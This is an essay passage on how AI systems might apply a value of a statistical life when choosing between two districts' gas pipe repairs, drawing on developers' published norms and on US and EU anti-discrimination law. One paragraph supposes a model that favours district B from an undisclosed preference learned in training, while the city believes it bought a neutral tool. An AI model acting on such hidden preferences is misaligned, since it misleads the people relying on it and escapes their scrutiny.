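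A federal agency also applies its VSL to many decisions, so scale alone doesn't set AI apart. But the same model might decide about pipes, roads and clinics, and then district A would lose every time. After ten such decisions, its residents would face an extra risk of about 30 in 10,000. If separate offices made those decisions under separate rules, district A would probably win some.

One advantage of using a single model is that a tester can give it the two-district problem hundreds of times, swap the incomes and see whether the choice changes. Nobody can do that with a thousand officials. A developer who finds a fault in the model can also correct it everywhere at once.

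Using the same value of a life for every country would still be a mistake. The same model might help a Kenyan ministry spend Kenyan taxes and help an international fund divide money between Kenya and Ohio. Scaling the value to Kenyan incomes suits only the ministry, because its taxpayers get the protection they pay for. The organisation that deploys a model therefore has to tell it whose money is being spent.

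An AI system may also apply a value that nobody chose. Officials do this too. Sunstein points out that when they choose how strict to make a rule, they put a price on risk whether or not they state it. But voters and courts can ask an official for reasons. If a language model favours B because of something it learned in training, the developer may not know about the preference, and the city may believe it bought a neutral tool.

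People in A would have trouble finding out, because they never talk to the system and see only a crew at work in B. When a VSL is published, people can object to it, as older Americans did when the EPA discounted their lives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and be able to raise concerns about fairness. For the gas pipes, that would mean publishing the value of a life, the estimated deaths in each district and the reason for the choice. The residents of A might want to challenge the estimate of three deaths even more than the value of a life, because if the estimate were one, the crew would go to B even under a uniform VSL.

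### What developers' published norms cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Neither company's general principles amount to a rule for the two districts.

Askell and colleagues mostly prefer to give Claude good judgment instead of fixed rules. They want it to weigh costs against benefits, considering factors such as the probability and severity of harm, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Their unranked list of values that may conflict includes "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and the protection of vulnerable groups.

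Most of this favours A, where more people would die and where people have less money to protect themselves. Concern for consent and respect for people's right to make their own choices support letting A keep its $1,800 when A is the one paying. But the guidance on weighing costs and benefits doesn't mention income or put a price on a life. An economist could argue that counting each person's willingness to pay treats people equally, because it applies the same method to everyone.

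The guidance is also more specific about users than about other people. By default, Claude should never facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics, even if a business instructs it to. In the pipe example, the user is an employee of the fund, and the residents are third parties. Claude should still give weight to the residents' interests and refuse instructions that would cause them significant harm. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect others, though those codes don't specify how much to spend per death averted.

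Suppose the gas company tells Claude to rank repairs by expected damages. Claude should generally follow unusual instructions that have a plausible business reason, such as saving money. But it should give the company less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do, and this one could lead to three deaths instead of two. A cautious response would be to point that out and ask for another rule. Different versions of Claude might well respond differently, because the guidance leaves the matter to judgment.

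Anthropic's constitution also offers a reason to set the value of life in advance. It says clear rules make most sense when errors are so severe that people must be able to predict and check a model's behaviour. Decisions about who gets protection from a fatal risk seem to meet that description. A written value of life would let an auditor check each choice, which is hard to do with a general instruction to be fair. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so anyone buying one for public safety work would need to ask what guides it instead.

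In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. A repair fund that never specifies a value of life creates such a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

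These values support different choices. Three foreseeable deaths are worse than two. Professional norms would favor A at an American agency, which uses a uniform VSL, and B at a company that manages its expected liabilities. "Circumstances" could include income, but the word doesn't settle whether a low income should strengthen a person's claim to protection or lower the value of protecting them.

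The emphasis on human agency is more useful when people pay for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. A model would be doing that if it assumed people in A would refuse the repair because they earn $40,000, or if it bought the repair for them with their own money because a uniform VSL implied they should want it.

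Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Either company could fix this for safety tradeoffs by publishing a worked example like the one about the two districts, with the answers it expects when a public fund pays and when the residents pay.

### Anti-discrimination law

American anti-discrimination law does little to protect people in A if the system sorts them by income. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas school-funding system that left poorer districts with less money, and declined to review it as strictly as it would review discrimination by race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, but doesn't mention income.

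If most people in A were Black and most people in B were white, an income-scaled VSL would also disadvantage Black residents. They might still have trouble suing under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't use it to challenge unequal effects alone. The residents would need to show intent, which is harder when the ranking comes from a model's training and nobody wrote it down.

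European law comes closer to covering wealth, because Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin and property, among other grounds. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it would not automatically apply to a city's repair fund or a private gas company. The German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics covers driverless cars in unavoidable accidents.

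Anthropic's default against illegal discrimination refers to protected characteristics and to users. In the United States, income is generally not a protected characteristic, and the residents of A aren't users, so a developer or public agency that wants the residents of A to count equally has to say so itself. Even a law that banned discrimination by income would not determine how much to spend on safety, because a company that repaired neither district would treat both equally.

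### Refusing to price lives

Some people would keep money values out of such decisions altogether, partly because a price can turn a duty into an expense. For example, a gas company that knows its leaking pipes will probably kill five people may leave them unrepaired because the damages are cheaper than the repairs. People also object to prices that follow income. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* criticises an earlier proposal by Sunstein to use a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for rules that mostly benefit rich people, such as a limit on toxins in caviar. Under the proposal, such rules would necessarily be stricter than rules that protect the poor.

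Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) takes a milder position, defending the uniform VSL by arguing that society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each member's life. That duty must be defined more exactly before software can apply it. If it means spending the same amount per expected death averted, it favours A. Equal spending per resident would give each district $9 million of the $18 million, half the cost of either repair.

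An AI system could choose without putting a price on lives. It could count deaths and choose A, or toss a coin, which would give everyone the same chance of protection but avert only 2.5 deaths on average. It could also limit each person's risk. The risk in both districts exceeds the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 that British regulators apply to the public around nuclear plants, so under that limit the company would have to repair both, whatever the cost. But the company has only one crew, and the limit wouldn't determine which district it should visit first.

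The standard reply is that nobody can avoid putting a price on lives. Kwak (2010) argues that people value lives either implicitly or explicitly and might as well do it explicitly. Sunstein likewise thinks the question is which VSL to have, not whether to have one. Suppose the fund has two crews but only $18 million. Repairing A costs $6 million per expected death averted. If the government then declines to add $18 million for B, it turns down the chance to avert expected deaths at $9 million each, even if nobody involved thought about a price. A strict limit on risk also implies a price, because meeting it in both districts costs $36 million and averts five expected deaths, or $7.2 million each.

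A fund's spending can imply a price per death averted that nobody judged to be right. One fund might stop at $6 million because its budget ran out, while another spends $60 million because a minister wanted a new bridge. The best argument for writing these figures down is that people can then see the difference and move money from the second fund to the first, which would avert more deaths.

But the reply doesn't support pricing lives by income. A fund that counts lives and stops when its money runs out also implies a price, but that price is the same in both districts. Someone can accept that every budget implies a value for life and still object to a system that would spend up to $20 million to prevent a death in B but only $5 million in A.
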